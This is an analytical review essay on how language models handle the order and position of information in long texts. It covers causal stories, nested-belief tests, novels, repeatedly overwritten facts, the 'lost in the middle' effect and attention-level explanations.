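In one story with branching causes, heavy rain causes both a power cut and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. The power cut and the floods don't cause each other, so a single chain would misrepresent the story. Extracting the graph did not significantly improve accuracy on branching CauseNet stories. This fits the idea that the chain format helped, but accuracy on these stories was already fairly high, which left less room for a gain.

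Extraction didn't always work on stories told in reverse either. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o scored 92.4% on expected links in reverse web-sentence stories when it answered directly, but only 57.9% when the answers came from its extracted chain. Random ordering would get half the pairs right. The 2026 version reports that, with extraction, performance on reverse stories is competitive with performance on forward ones for CauseNet material. The benefit of extraction is well supported for random-event stories but less settled for stories built from sentences that people wrote.

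Newer models have since overtaken all the models behind these results. The 2026 version also includes GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, which scored similarly on forward and reverse versions of the random-event stories. It made a few more mistakes on forward stories than many of the older models, which Yamin and colleagues take as a sign that it was reasoning and not following a simple shortcut. This is weak evidence, since models make mistakes for many reasons. The similar scores in both directions are much better evidence that it didn't depend on the order of telling.

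### The first and last containers in Hi-ToM

An older result concerns the start and end of the story. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses longer versions of the Sally-Anne test, with five characters and an average of about seven containers. The characters enter a room, may move an object, and leave one after another. Some stories also include false claims about where the object is. The questions range from where the object really is to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is, and the model picks its answer from a list of containers.

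In June 2023, He and colleagues tested GPT-4, which answered just under 60% of the questions correctly. In the longest stories, which have three chapters, it did better when the right answer was the first or last container in the story than when it was one in the middle. Claude-instant, a small Anthropic model of the time, showed a similar pattern.

In some older collections of false-belief stories, the right answer was always one of the last two containers, so a model could do well by favouring the end. Hi-ToM avoids this weakness by spreading the right answers fairly evenly through the story, with 28.7% in the first quarter, 27.2% in the second, 18.8% in the third and 25.3% in the last. A model that always chose the last container would do badly on Hi-ToM.

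An even spread doesn't explain the advantage at the ends, though. Suppose a model works out the answer to half of all questions and otherwise guesses the first or the last container with equal probability. It scores 75% when the right answer is at either end and 50% when it is in the middle. Another model with no preference for any container could get the same scores because it retrieves information from the ends of the story more reliably. He and colleagues sorted the results by the position of the right answer. To tell these models apart, they would need to sort the wrong answers by the position of the container the model chose.

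The questions may also differ in difficulty. For example, a story might start with a pear in a chest. Emma leaves the room. Aiden moves the pear to a crate and leaves, and then Isabella moves it to a drawer.

| Question | Right answer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the pear really? | drawer | last |
| Where does Aiden think it is? | crate | middle |
| Where does Aiden think Emma thinks it is? | chest | first |

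If nobody makes claims about the object afterwards, the answer to a nested question is wherever the object was when the first of the characters named in the question left. More deeply nested questions therefore tend to have answers from earlier in the story. The answer to the question about the object's real location is often the last container, and GPT-4 got almost all of those questions right. GPT-4 could therefore do better on answers from the end of the story partly because a larger share of those questions are easy. The link between nesting depth and answer position is weaker but still present in three-chapter stories, where a question can concern an object from an earlier chapter.

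Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the advantage at the start, because nested questions are the hard ones. But if a character leaves before anything moves, their belief is easy to work out, because the reader can ignore every later move. Comparing first, middle and last answers within a single type of question would show how much of the advantage remains.

GPT-4 also made an error that doesn't depend on position: it often answered a nested question as if it were the simpler question about one character's belief. It gave both questions the same answer in 72.4% of second-order cases, although the correct answers matched in only 30.9%. For fourth-order questions, the figures were 59.8% and 22.2%. In the pear story, this error would make GPT-4 answer "crate" when asked where Aiden thinks Emma thinks the pear is. Because the crate appears in the middle of the story, a test that tracked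 only position would record the wrong answer without showing its cause.

### Whole novels

Results from generated stories may not hold for published books. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2025 on forty English novels from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. The novels were sorted into four groups by length, from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. The models summarised each novel with one sentence per chapter, gave the last known location of every character, and estimated how much time passes in the story.

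Nobody had written correct answers for forty novels, so Hamilton and colleagues compared each model with itself. They ran the tasks on single chapters, combined the results and measured how closely the model's answers for the whole book agreed with them. A score of 1 means full agreement. The scores therefore measure consistency, and a model could be consistently wrong. The four models that could take in the longest novels scored as follows:

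| Model | Summary, under 32,000 tokens | Summary, over 128,000 | Locations, under 32,000 | Locations, over 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Randomly paired answers would score between 0.24 and 0.29 on summaries and about zero on locations. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. But three models' summary scores hardly changed with length, so the evidence for this conclusion comes largely from the other tasks. Location scores were poor even for the shortest novels, which suggests that length was only part of the problem.

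The models estimated the passage of time about as well from just the title and author as from the full text, so their estimates are little evidence of how well they read. The location task depends most clearly on the book itself, because its scores fell almost to zero without the text, while summary scores fell by roughly a third.

Hamilton and colleagues asked about the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each book's chapters, rather than comparing early passages with late ones. A longer part reaches later into the book but also contains more text, so the study can't separate the effect of position from the effect of length. Measuring position would require passages of equal length from the beginning, middle and end.

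When the models had to report on only the opening chapters, removing the rest of the novel improved their scores, most of all for the shortest parts of the longest books. One possible reason is recency bias. A model asked where everyone is at the end of chapter 10, for example, may give their locations in chapter 40. Or the additional text may simply make every answer less reliable. Counting how many of the wrong locations came from later chapters would settle which explanation is right, but the similarity scores don't include that information.

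Hamilton and colleagues also shuffled the chapters. This lowered the summary and location scores, but mainly when the question concerned a short opening part of the book. A model asked about the first quarter of the chapters may use the first quarter of the text, which contains mostly the wrong chapters after shuffling. Shuffling would matter less when the question covers the whole book, because every chapter belongs in the answer, wherever it appears. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that some models follow a linear story inflexibly. The result fits that explanation too, but it doesn't show that a model mistook the order of telling for the order of events.

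Other tests on fiction have the same limitation. Hamilton and colleagues point out that in NoCha, an earlier benchmark of questions about novels, open-weight models scored close to chance on texts averaging 127,000 tokens, but that the results don't show where in the text the models began to fail.

### Lean or loss of accuracy?

As with StorySim, lower accuracy alone doesn't show that a model favours a particular answer, and the evidence that models do so varies a good deal between these studies.

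| Study | Loss of accuracy | Evidence of a lean in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues, order of telling | clear in older models, closed in GPT-5 Thinking | suggestive, because a wrong "no" can also mean a missed link |
| Yamin and colleagues, world knowledge | clear in GPT-4o | strong, because the written reasoning rejects links that it has found |
| He and colleagues, first and last containers | lower when the answer is in the middle | unknown without the positions of the wrong answers |
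| He and colleagues, nested beliefs | falls as questions get deeper | strong, towards the answer to a simpler question |
| Hamilton and colleagues, novels | clear on locations, mixed on summaries | not measured |

The lowest score in the CauseNet stories was GPT-4o's 27.4%. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions gives about 50%, so something was biasing GPT-4o towards the wrong answer. But GPT-4o scored only 48.0% on the same links in forward stories, where the order of telling should have helped. Background knowledge probably caused much of the bias, with reverse telling making it worse.

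## When a fact changes, do models answer with the old version or the new one?

GPT-4o's mistakes on causal stories were hard to interpret because its answers could also reflect general knowledge about what usually causes what. Arbitrary facts that keep changing avoid this problem. Suppose a text places Ana in the kitchen, then the garden, then the attic, and so on. General knowledge gives a model no reason to prefer one room. A tester can then ask where Ana was first and where she is now. A model that favours early text should do better on the first question, and a model that favours late text should do better on the second. Both questions are about the same text, so its wording, order and length can't explain a gap between the scores.

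The question about her current location tests for proactive interference, and the question about her first location tests for retroactive interference.

### A list of overwritten values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a list. Each entry gives a category and a value, such as "visual art: Pollock", and a later entry, such as "visual art: seascape", replaces that value. The list mixes 46 categories in random order, with no category appearing twice in a row. The model then has to give the latest value of every category. Wang and Sun varied the number of values per category from 3 to 400.

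Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of values per category doubled, even though a recency bias should help here. With 400 values per category, the list has 18,400 entries, but the latest value of any one category is on average only about 46 entries from the end. Medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy. At 400 values, the large ones still did fairly well, but all except one of the medium-sized ones had dropped to zero.

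The length of the list alone doesn't cause the collapse. Wang and Sun kept the list at a fixed length, with either 125 or 350 values per category, and changed how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. However, the instructions named the categories in advance, so a model that had to report only two could ignore most of the list as it read.

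Some small models can follow a single fact through dozens of changes. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, changed one attribute of one person, such as a mood or a favourite animal. Qwen2.5-7B gave the latest value at least 96% of the time with up to 32 values, and 81% of the time with 64. Mistral 7B did so only 44% of the time with 16 values, so the limit varies a lot between models of similar size.

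The wrong answers are more useful for telling whether models favor older or newer values. Wang and Sun found that when each category had few values, the wrong answers were mostly the value just before the latest one. With more values, the errors came from much earlier in the list. With the most values, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, but a substantial share of errors still came from the earliest values of each category.

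An outdated value can still appear late in the text. If Ana goes from the kitchen to the garden, the attic and then the cellar, a model that answers "attic" when asked where she is now has given an old value. But the attic is the second-to-last place in the text, so this error isn't evidence that the model relies on early context. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that models given plain lists favoured the most recent old value and never gave the first one.

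Wang and Sun also tried telling models, partway through the list, to forget all previous values of a category. This barely helped, and the errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction, which a fixed bias towards the start of the text would not explain. A fake conversation worked better, with a question about the values so far and an invented answer, followed by a request to track a new batch. With this in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per category as it otherwise did with 30 to 45.

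### Asking for the first value as well

Wang and Sun asked only for the latest value, so their results can't show whether the first value would have been easier to recall. Chattaraj and Raj asked for both. Their lists also have 46 categories, with 3 to 300 values each, and every value is a real member of its category. They tested 54 models and compared the two questions on the 39 with complete results.

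With three values per category, average accuracy was 94% for both the first value and the latest. With 300, it was 25% for the first and 3% for the latest. First-value accuracy was still 96% at 50 values, then fell to 73% at 100 and about 45% at 200.

Chattaraj and Raj also gave each model a score for each question, combining its accuracy at all six list lengths. A model with perfect accuracy throughout would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher for first values than for latest values, by 69.5 points on average, but the gap varied enormously:

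| Model | First-value score | Latest-value score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 | 164.4 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 138.7 | 100.3 | 38.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 | 8.1 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 tied for the top score on first values but came 35th on latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly the same on both and had the highest latest-value score. The other six Claude models also had gaps between the two scores that were well below average.

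Chattaraj and Raj see a general primacy bias in transformers, the type of network behind all 39 models they tested. In a transformer that reads from left to right, every later token can draw on the early ones, which may give early text more influence. But that shared design can't explain on its own why the gap is 8 points for one model and 164 for another. Differences in training or in how the models answer must also matter.

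In Chattaraj and Raj's tests, model size accounted for about half of the variation in first-value scores and almost none of the variation in latest-value scores. Wang and Sun, by contrast, found that larger models did better on latest values. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the results differ because they tested more models that use only some of their parameters at a time, which makes total size a poor guide to capacity. They also had to estimate the sizes of the proprietary models.

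### What kinds of mistakes did the models make?

Chattaraj and Raj sorted about 15,000 errors from all 54 models by type:

| Type of error | First-value question | Latest-value question |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Value that was nowhere in the list | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly right | 1.8% | 0.7% |

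Missing answers make up over two-fifths of the errors on latest values. Like DeepSeek-R1's unfinished replies in StorySim, they do not show whether a model favors old or new values. Invented values were very rare, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's finding that they became common at high loads.

Chattaraj and Raj placed the other wrong values on a scale from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end) to see where they came from. With three values per category, the average position of wrong answers was 0.72 for the first-value question and 0.12 for the latest-value question. They take this as evidence of two opposite biases.

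Much of that contrast would appear by chance. If the scale covers each category's own values, the three values are at 0, 0.5 and 1. A wrong answer to the first-value question must be the second or third value, so random wrong answers would average 0.75. For the latest-value question, they would average 0.25. The observed 0.72 is close to chance, but the 0.12 shows a lean toward early values, since it means the first value made up about three-quarters of the wrong answers to the latest-value question.

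But models rarely made mistakes on lists that short. As the lists grew, both averages moved towards 0.5, the average that random picks would give. The average position therefore shows no lean towards early values on the long lists, where latest-value accuracy collapsed. There could still be such a lean if the models gave many very early values and many very late ones, because these can have the same average as an even spread.

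### Are the two questions equally hard?

Chattaraj and Raj describe each list as 46 initial entries followed by the updates, so the first 46 entries would contain each category exactly once, with its first value. By a rough calculation, the last 46 entries contain only about 64% of the categories, and a model would have to go back around 200 entries to find all of them. It would also have to check that no later entry replaces each entry it finds.

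The first-value question may be easier for this reason alone. Adding a final block in which every category appears once would make the beginning and end of the text more alike. If the gap remained, it would be much better evidence of a preference for early text.

The claim that every model does better on first values could also depend on which models were included. It covers the 39 with complete results, while the other 15 finished only some of the shorter lists. If their results are incomplete because of how they handle long lists, the 39 are a biased sample.

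o1's latest-value score of 22.0 also looks odd. A model would get this score if it were always right with three values per category and always wrong with ten or more. Random guessing among ten values would be right 10% of the time. So o1 may have consistently given an early value, which would be extreme early-context reliance, or it may have failed for a technical reason. Wang and Sun report that reasoning models ran out of room on longer lists, but o1 still answered the first-value question almost perfectly on the longest ones. Working through every update in order would take far more room than copying the opening entries, so the limit could have affected only the latest-value question.

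GPT-5's first-value score of 186.4 is also too high. Its listed accuracy at 300 values is 38%, so it could score only about 182 even with perfect accuracy at all other lengths. Llama 3.2 3B has a first-value accuracy of 0% with three values per category but 76% with 300. Five models from three companies have exactly the same first-value score, 162.5. The average gap is probably too large to come from a few bad entries, but these problems make comparisons between individual models, including the striking one for o1, much less reliable.

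Finally, the lists are very unlike stories. They have no plot, and they require tracking 46 facts that may each change hundreds of times. Guo and colleagues found that with a single changing variable, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 prompts correctly when 256 old values came before the current one.

Short stories are easier still for models. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short narratives in which characters carry up to four objects between locations, and asked where one object ended up. Llama 3.3 70B, which struggled on the long lists, was almost always right. People reading under a time limit did worse. When they had to write the answer themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on stories with three moving objects. The failure caused by hundreds of changes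 in a list evidently doesn't occur with a few changes in readable prose.

### Facts that change through a long text

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, tested how models handle facts that change in novel-length texts. Their benchmark, OAKS, splits each text into pieces of about 2,000 tokens. After each piece, the model is given all the text so far, up to the limit of its context window, and answers the same questions again. The right answer to a typical question changes between four and five times.

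One of its two datasets, OAKS-Novel, has 870 multiple-choice questions about 39 novels. One question about *Pride and Prejudice* asks for Elizabeth's opinion of Mr. Darcy, which changes as she learns more about him. Readers who knew the books marked the right answer for each piece of a novel and copied the sentence that justified each change.

The other dataset, OAKS-BABI, has about 1,200 questions on simple statements about people and objects that are scattered through unrelated novel text. Only 7% ask for a single current state, such as "Where is Daniel?". The rest require the model to count events (such as how many times Sandra has moved), compare two people or places, or connect several facts.

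These are the average accuracies, with the questions grouped by how often the right answer changes:

| Questions | OAKS-BABI | OAKS-Novel |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.4% | 57.5% |
| Few changes | 42.2% | 65.4% |
| Moderate number of changes | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Many changes | 33.3% | 53.0% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro did much better than average, with 66.3% on OAKS-BABI and 75.5% on OAKS-Novel, but it also lost accuracy when answers changed often.

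The decline fits proactive interference, but there are other explanations. A model that overlooks one of Sandra's moves will give an outdated count, even though the text never stated that count. This error comes from missing an event rather than choosing an old value over a new one. Questions whose answers change often may also be harder for other reasons. In OAKS-BABI, the simple "Where is Daniel?" type has about nine changes per question, roughly twice as many as the other types, so the groups contain different mixes of question types.

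Kim and colleagues also used OAKS-BABI to track how models' answers changed from one piece to the next. When the right answer changed, the models switched to the new right answer 38% of the time and kept a wrong one 21% of the time. When the right answer stayed the same, they switched to a wrong answer 32% of the time. Some models changed their answers too often and others too rarely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B switched to a wrong answer 46.5% of the time when nothing relevant had changed, while Google's Gemma 3 27B more often kept an answer that was already wrong.

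A general reliance on early text should mostly make models keep old answers, so it doesn't explain the frequent unnecessary changes well. Some of these changes may be random, because the model reads the text afresh for every answer and Kim and colleagues ran most models with some randomness in their choice of words. Gemini 2.5, which they ran without this randomness, was one of the models that changed their answers least. But Gemma 3 also changed its answers relatively rarely, apparently with the usual randomness, so randomness can't be the whole explanation.

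Keeping a wrong answer isn't clear evidence of early-context reliance either, because the answer may never have been right. With the labels in OAKS-Novel, a better test would be to count how many wrong answers were right for an earlier piece of the same novel and how many become right only later. Answers that become right only later can't come from a positional shortcut, since the model hasn't received that part of the text yet. They would suggest that the model already knew the plot.

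### Two versions or three hundred

The studies of changing facts point more towards over-reliance on early context than towards recency bias, which people usually suspect. The best evidence is that models found first values easier than latest values in the same lists. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the opening block helps with first values and the wrong answers on long lists are not clearly skewed towards early values.

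When only two statements conflict, models often favor the later one. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that when a user and a document each asserted an answer, models relied more on whichever assertion came just before the question. On commonsense questions, moving the document's assertion to that position raised median reliance on it from 21.7% to 35.8%. Similarly, *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models generally handled conflicting sources better when the more recent source also came later in the prompt.

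Even with few versions, the direction of the bias varies by model and task. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), which gives models contradictory sources of different quality, Llama models relied more on earlier sources, GPT-4o often relied more on the last one, and Gemma models were mostly unaffected by order. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) found that models drew most on the first quarter of a text and least on the last quarter, even when the text had only about 50 sentences.

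Differences in the number of competing versions could explain why many of these results seem to conflict. Suppose a model is nine times as likely to choose the latest value as any particular older one. It would choose the latest value 90% of the time if there were one older value, but only about 3% of the time (9 in 308) if there were 299. The latest value would still be its most likely choice, but its answer would almost always be outdated because there would be so many older values.

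This can't be the full explanation, because a model asked for the first value has just as many wrong values to choose from. To reach 25% accuracy on that question, it would have to be about 100 times as likely to choose the first value as any particular later one. The first value's advantage could come from a real bias toward early text, or from the opening block, which makes first values easy to find.

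A tester could separate these possibilities with a story about Ana. The tester would vary her number of moves from one to several hundred, make her first and last locations equally easy to find, and record which room the model names when it gets her current location wrong. If the errors depend on the number of versions, the wrong answers should spread over more rooms as her moves accumulate. If the model relies on early context, the first few rooms should make up more than their share of the wrong answers, however often she moves.

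## Is the right passage lost, or is the wrong one chosen?

Suppose Ana moves from the kitchen to the garden and finally to the attic in a long story, and a model asked where she is now answers "garden". This may be an access failure, in which the model failed to retrieve the sentence about the attic, perhaps because it uses that part of the text poorly. Or it may be a selection failure, in which the sentences about the garden and the attic were both available and the model picked the outdated one.

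Moving the attic sentence or cutting irrelevant text should help with an access failure, but a selection failure may persist as long as the garden sentence remains in the text. The answer alone rarely shows which failure occurred, because "garden" is also the best answer available to a model that missed the attic sentence.

### The U-shaped curve

The idea that models lose material in the middle of a text comes mainly from 2023 experiments by Liu and colleagues. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. A search program supplied other passages that matched the question well but did not contain the answer. Accuracy was high when the paragraph with the answer was near the beginning or end of the input, and low when it was in the middle. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy could drop by more than 20%.

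GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions from memory, without any documents, and 88.3% when it received only the right document. When it received 20 or 30 documents with the right one in the worst position, it scored below 56.1%. Missing the right document doesn't easily explain this on its own, because the model could still have answered from memory. The other documents must have done some harm, either by supplying wrong answers or by making the model less likely to answer from memory. Liu and colleagues checked only whether a right answer appeared in the reply, so their results don't show how often the model took its answer from a wrong document.

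Liu and colleagues' other task involved no prior knowledge. The model received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but several other models did worst on pairs in the middle, and the lowest score was 45.6%. Every model became nearly perfect when the question appeared both before and after the list, which shows that the models could retrieve pairs from the middle. A model that processes text from left to right can't use the question while processing the list unless the question comes first. On the Wikipedia questions, repeating the question hardly changed the U-shape.

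The U-shaped curve doesn't always appear. In the same study, the two larger Llama 2 models showed it, but the smallest favoured only the end of the text. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports no detectable effect from placing a coding agent's instructions at five positions in a file, although the experiment could have missed a small one.

### How full is the context window?

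Some studies of very long inputs found no U-shape either. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed because they filled different shares of their models' context windows. An input of 6,000 tokens fills most of an 8,000-token window but only a small part of a 128,000-token one.

One study tested six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, using inputs that filled 6% to 100% of each model's context window. The relevant text stood at the start, middle or end, surrounded by irrelevant text. When the input filled up to about half the window, accuracy followed a U-shape, lowest for text in the middle. With longer inputs, accuracy for text at the start fell to the level of the middle or lower, while accuracy for text at the end held up. With a full window, Llama 3 70B did best on text at the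 end and worst on text at the start. Most novels would fill less than half of a million-token window, so if the same pattern holds for a model with a window that size, its accuracy would be lowest for passages in the middle of the novel.

Each item came with two yes-or-no questions. Suppose John's kitchen has a marble floor and Ethan is in John's kitchen. The retrieval question is whether the kitchen has a marble floor, and the reasoning question is whether Ethan is in a room with one. When the models got the retrieval question wrong, they answered the reasoning question correctly 35% to 52% of the time. When they got it right, that rose to 72% to 82%, and the position of the text mattered much less. Veseli and colleagues conclude that position affects reasoning mostly because it affects retrieval.

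The yes-or-no format weakens that conclusion. In the examples that Veseli and colleagues print, both questions in a pair have the same right answer. A model that answers "no" whenever it is unsure would get both right or both wrong, so its two scores would be correlated even if retrieval contributed nothing to reasoning. This may be why some models scored well below 50%, the level of random guessing, after a failed retrieval. Pairs with opposite answers would remove the problem.

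The relevant facts appeared in only one place, and the irrelevant text contained no competing version of them. A test like this can reveal when a model fails to access the right passage, but it gives the model little opportunity to choose the wrong one.

### Old values in place of the current one

Guo and colleagues designed their benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory, for texts that contain several versions of the same fact. It labels each wrong answer by where in the text it came from.

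In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, read lists that set one variable several times among unrelated lines, and had to give the latest value. It was right 91% of the time when a 20-line list contained two old values, and 38% when an 80-line list contained eight. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the same variable. Qwen was nearly perfect on lists of the same length that set the variable only once, so length alone doesn't explain the errors.

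With eight old values in the list, 44% of old-value errors named the most recent one, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Chattaraj and Raj, who used a different test, reported intrusions from early values instead. Old values are less common among errors on tests designed for other purposes. Guo and colleagues found that old values made up 26% of the errors on a test about objects in boxes, and only 1.4% on BABILong, which scatters simple facts through long texts.

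The benchmark also contains dialogues in which a user changes preferences. In one, the user first prefers visual learning material and then switches to reading. Later the user remarks that visual was an earlier choice and is no longer current. Qwen was asked for the latest explicit update and told that later mentions of earlier choices don't count, but it answered "visual".

To test for recency bias, Guo and colleagues took 600 dialogues and swapped that remark with a neutral exchange elsewhere in the conversation, changing nothing else. Qwen gave the old value 14.8% of the time when the remark came 20 to 32 messages before the question, and 36.7% when it came 2 to 8 messages before. GPT-4o never gave an old value. On a more varied set of 180 dialogues, the effect in Qwen was only 6.1 percentage points, and another small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such effect.

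The wording of the remark matters even more than its position. In the original dialogues, the user said something like "I am still thinking about" the old value when comparing options, which a reader could reasonably take as a change of mind. Qwen gave the old value in 84.8% of the dialogues with this wording, but in only 25.5% when the user said the choice was outdated.

### Is the current value still available inside the model?

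Guo and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to find out whether the current value was still available when a model gave an old one. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from those numbers. Guo and colleagues trained one to pick out the current preference from 21 possible values, using the hidden state just before the model answers, and tested it on dialogues it hadn't been trained on.

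When the models answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen and 82.2% for Llama, compared with 3.2% to 6.4% from probes trained on shuffled labels. The models evidently still encoded the current value, but a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use. After adjustment for length, the probabilities were about 7 points lower on errors than on correct answers, so the models may also have had slightly more trouble accessing the current value.

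A larger doubt is that this experiment used the original, ambiguous wording of the dialogues. Of Qwen's 589 old-value answers, 507 came from dialogues with the "still thinking about" remark, by a count from the published figures. If Qwen took the remark for a change of mind, it interpreted the user differently from the test's designers, rather than choosing an outdated value by mistake. Repeating the probe on the reworded dialogues would show how much the ambiguity matters.

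### Where does the attention go?

Attention is the step in a transformer that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. The model computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token. It scores each earlier token by how well its key matches the query, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%.

At the point of answering, Guo and colleagues measured how much of the attention on old and current values went to the old ones:

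old-value share = A(old) ÷ (A(old) + A(current)).

In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers. Llama made the same kind of error, but its difference was only 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, so this measure doesn't account for Llama's errors. In five open models, conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values even when the final answer was right.

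Stronger evidence comes from the list test, which has no ambiguous remarks. Guo and colleagues paired 120 lists on which Qwen failed with versions on which it succeeded. The successful versions had the same values in the same places, but the earlier lines set other variables. They then copied parts of Qwen's internal activity from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far this restored the current value's lead over the old one:

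| What they copied from the successful run | Share of the lead restored |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2% |
| Key of the current value | −21.3% |

Copying the current value's key from the successful run into the failed one made Qwen's error worse, but it should have helped if Qwen had stored that value badly. Copying the old values' keys removed about half the error. The old values matched the question too well, as expected if Qwen chose the wrong value.

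Guo and colleagues tested individual attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel, in Pythia-160M, a tiny research model. Removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of the errors, compared with 9% for removing random heads. But the current value also became harder to read in this model, with the probe's score for it falling from 81% just after the update to 35% by the final question. Access and selection failures can evidently occur together.

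### How old values add up

Guo and colleagues explain the effect of repeated updates with a simplified transformer that has one layer. Attention weights depend on the exponentials of the scores. If the current value's score is 2 higher than that of each of k old values, the current value's share of the attention is

e² ÷ (e² + k).

| Old values (k) | Attention on the current value | Attention on each old value |
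|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 8 | 48% | 6.5% |
| 64 | 10% | 1.4% |

The current value does worse only because there are more old values, as with the imagined model that was nine times as likely to choose the latest value as any older one. To keep 88% of the attention against 64 old values, it would need a score advantage of about 6.2 (2 plus the natural logarithm of 64).

This doesn't fully explain the errors. Even in the last row, the current value gets about seven times as much attention as any single old value. The simplified transformer picks a value at random in proportion to the attention it gets, but in most of the experiments the models always gave their most likely answer. A model that did so with the weights in this table would always be right, because an error would require at least one old value to get more attention than the current one.

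An old value is also more likely to overtake the current one as old values accumulate. If each old value independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 8% with 8 old values and 47% with 64. Measurements in Pythia fit this account. When the model answered wrongly, the strongest old value had a slightly higher average score than the current one in one of the model's most influential attention heads.

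### Redirecting attention

If models answer with old values because those values receive too much attention, shifting attention to the current value should correct the answers. Guo and colleagues used a program to find the old and current values in each dialogue, then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones at selected heads. For comparison, they left attention unchanged and inserted a message stating the current value just before the question.

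| Model | Original accuracy | Attention redirected | Reminder inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

Redirecting attention at random positions made almost no difference, so the gains depended on choosing the right positions. The method failed on Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the experiment. Guo and colleagues used a fixed adjustment for that model, while for the other four they varied the adjustment with each dialogue. The method requires the right answer in advance, so it can test the explanation but is not a practical remedy.

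This test is also less decisive than the copying experiment. Extra attention to the current value would help with an access failure too, and the dialogues contain the same ambiguous remarks as before.

The reminders help test for recency bias because they put the right answer immediately before the question, where a model that followed the latest text would use it. Llama 3.1 8B still got about a third of the questions wrong.

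### Why might a model favour either end?

Part of the answer may lie in the design of transformers. Most language models use causal masking, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Later tokens then pass on information they have taken from early ones, which increases the early tokens' influence over several layers.

A transformer also carries each token's own state forward and adds the result of attention to it, which favours the last token. A small calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a text has ten tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. These are the contributions of four of the tokens to the final state of the tenth:

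| | First | Fifth | Ninth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of attention | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two layers of attention | 29% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Two layers, with half of each token's state carried forward | 12% | 7% | 6% | 30% |

The bottom row has a lopsided U-shape, even though no token gives any position extra weight. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that causal masking favours early positions in deep networks, and that position encodings favouring nearby tokens partly offset this. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes the carried-forward states in its analysis and finds that the combination often produces a U-shape.

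Many models represent the order of tokens with rotary encoding, which makes attention scores rise and fall with distance like a sum of waves. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every ten tokens. If the current value is one token back and the old value is five tokens back, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. Moving both five tokens further back reverses the odds, even though their order is the same. Real models combine many waves and can learn to track order, so they needn't behave this erratically, but rotary encoding alone doesn't guarantee that the latest version of a fact gets the highest score.

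Measurements in real models only partly fit these theories. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh) estimates how much each word in a ten-word window contributes to predicting the next word. In four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, the weight on recent words grew from layer to layer, while the weight on the first words was small and shrank. Causal masking alone would produce the opposite pattern. But the next word usually depends on nearby words, so the result may not apply to questions about a long story.

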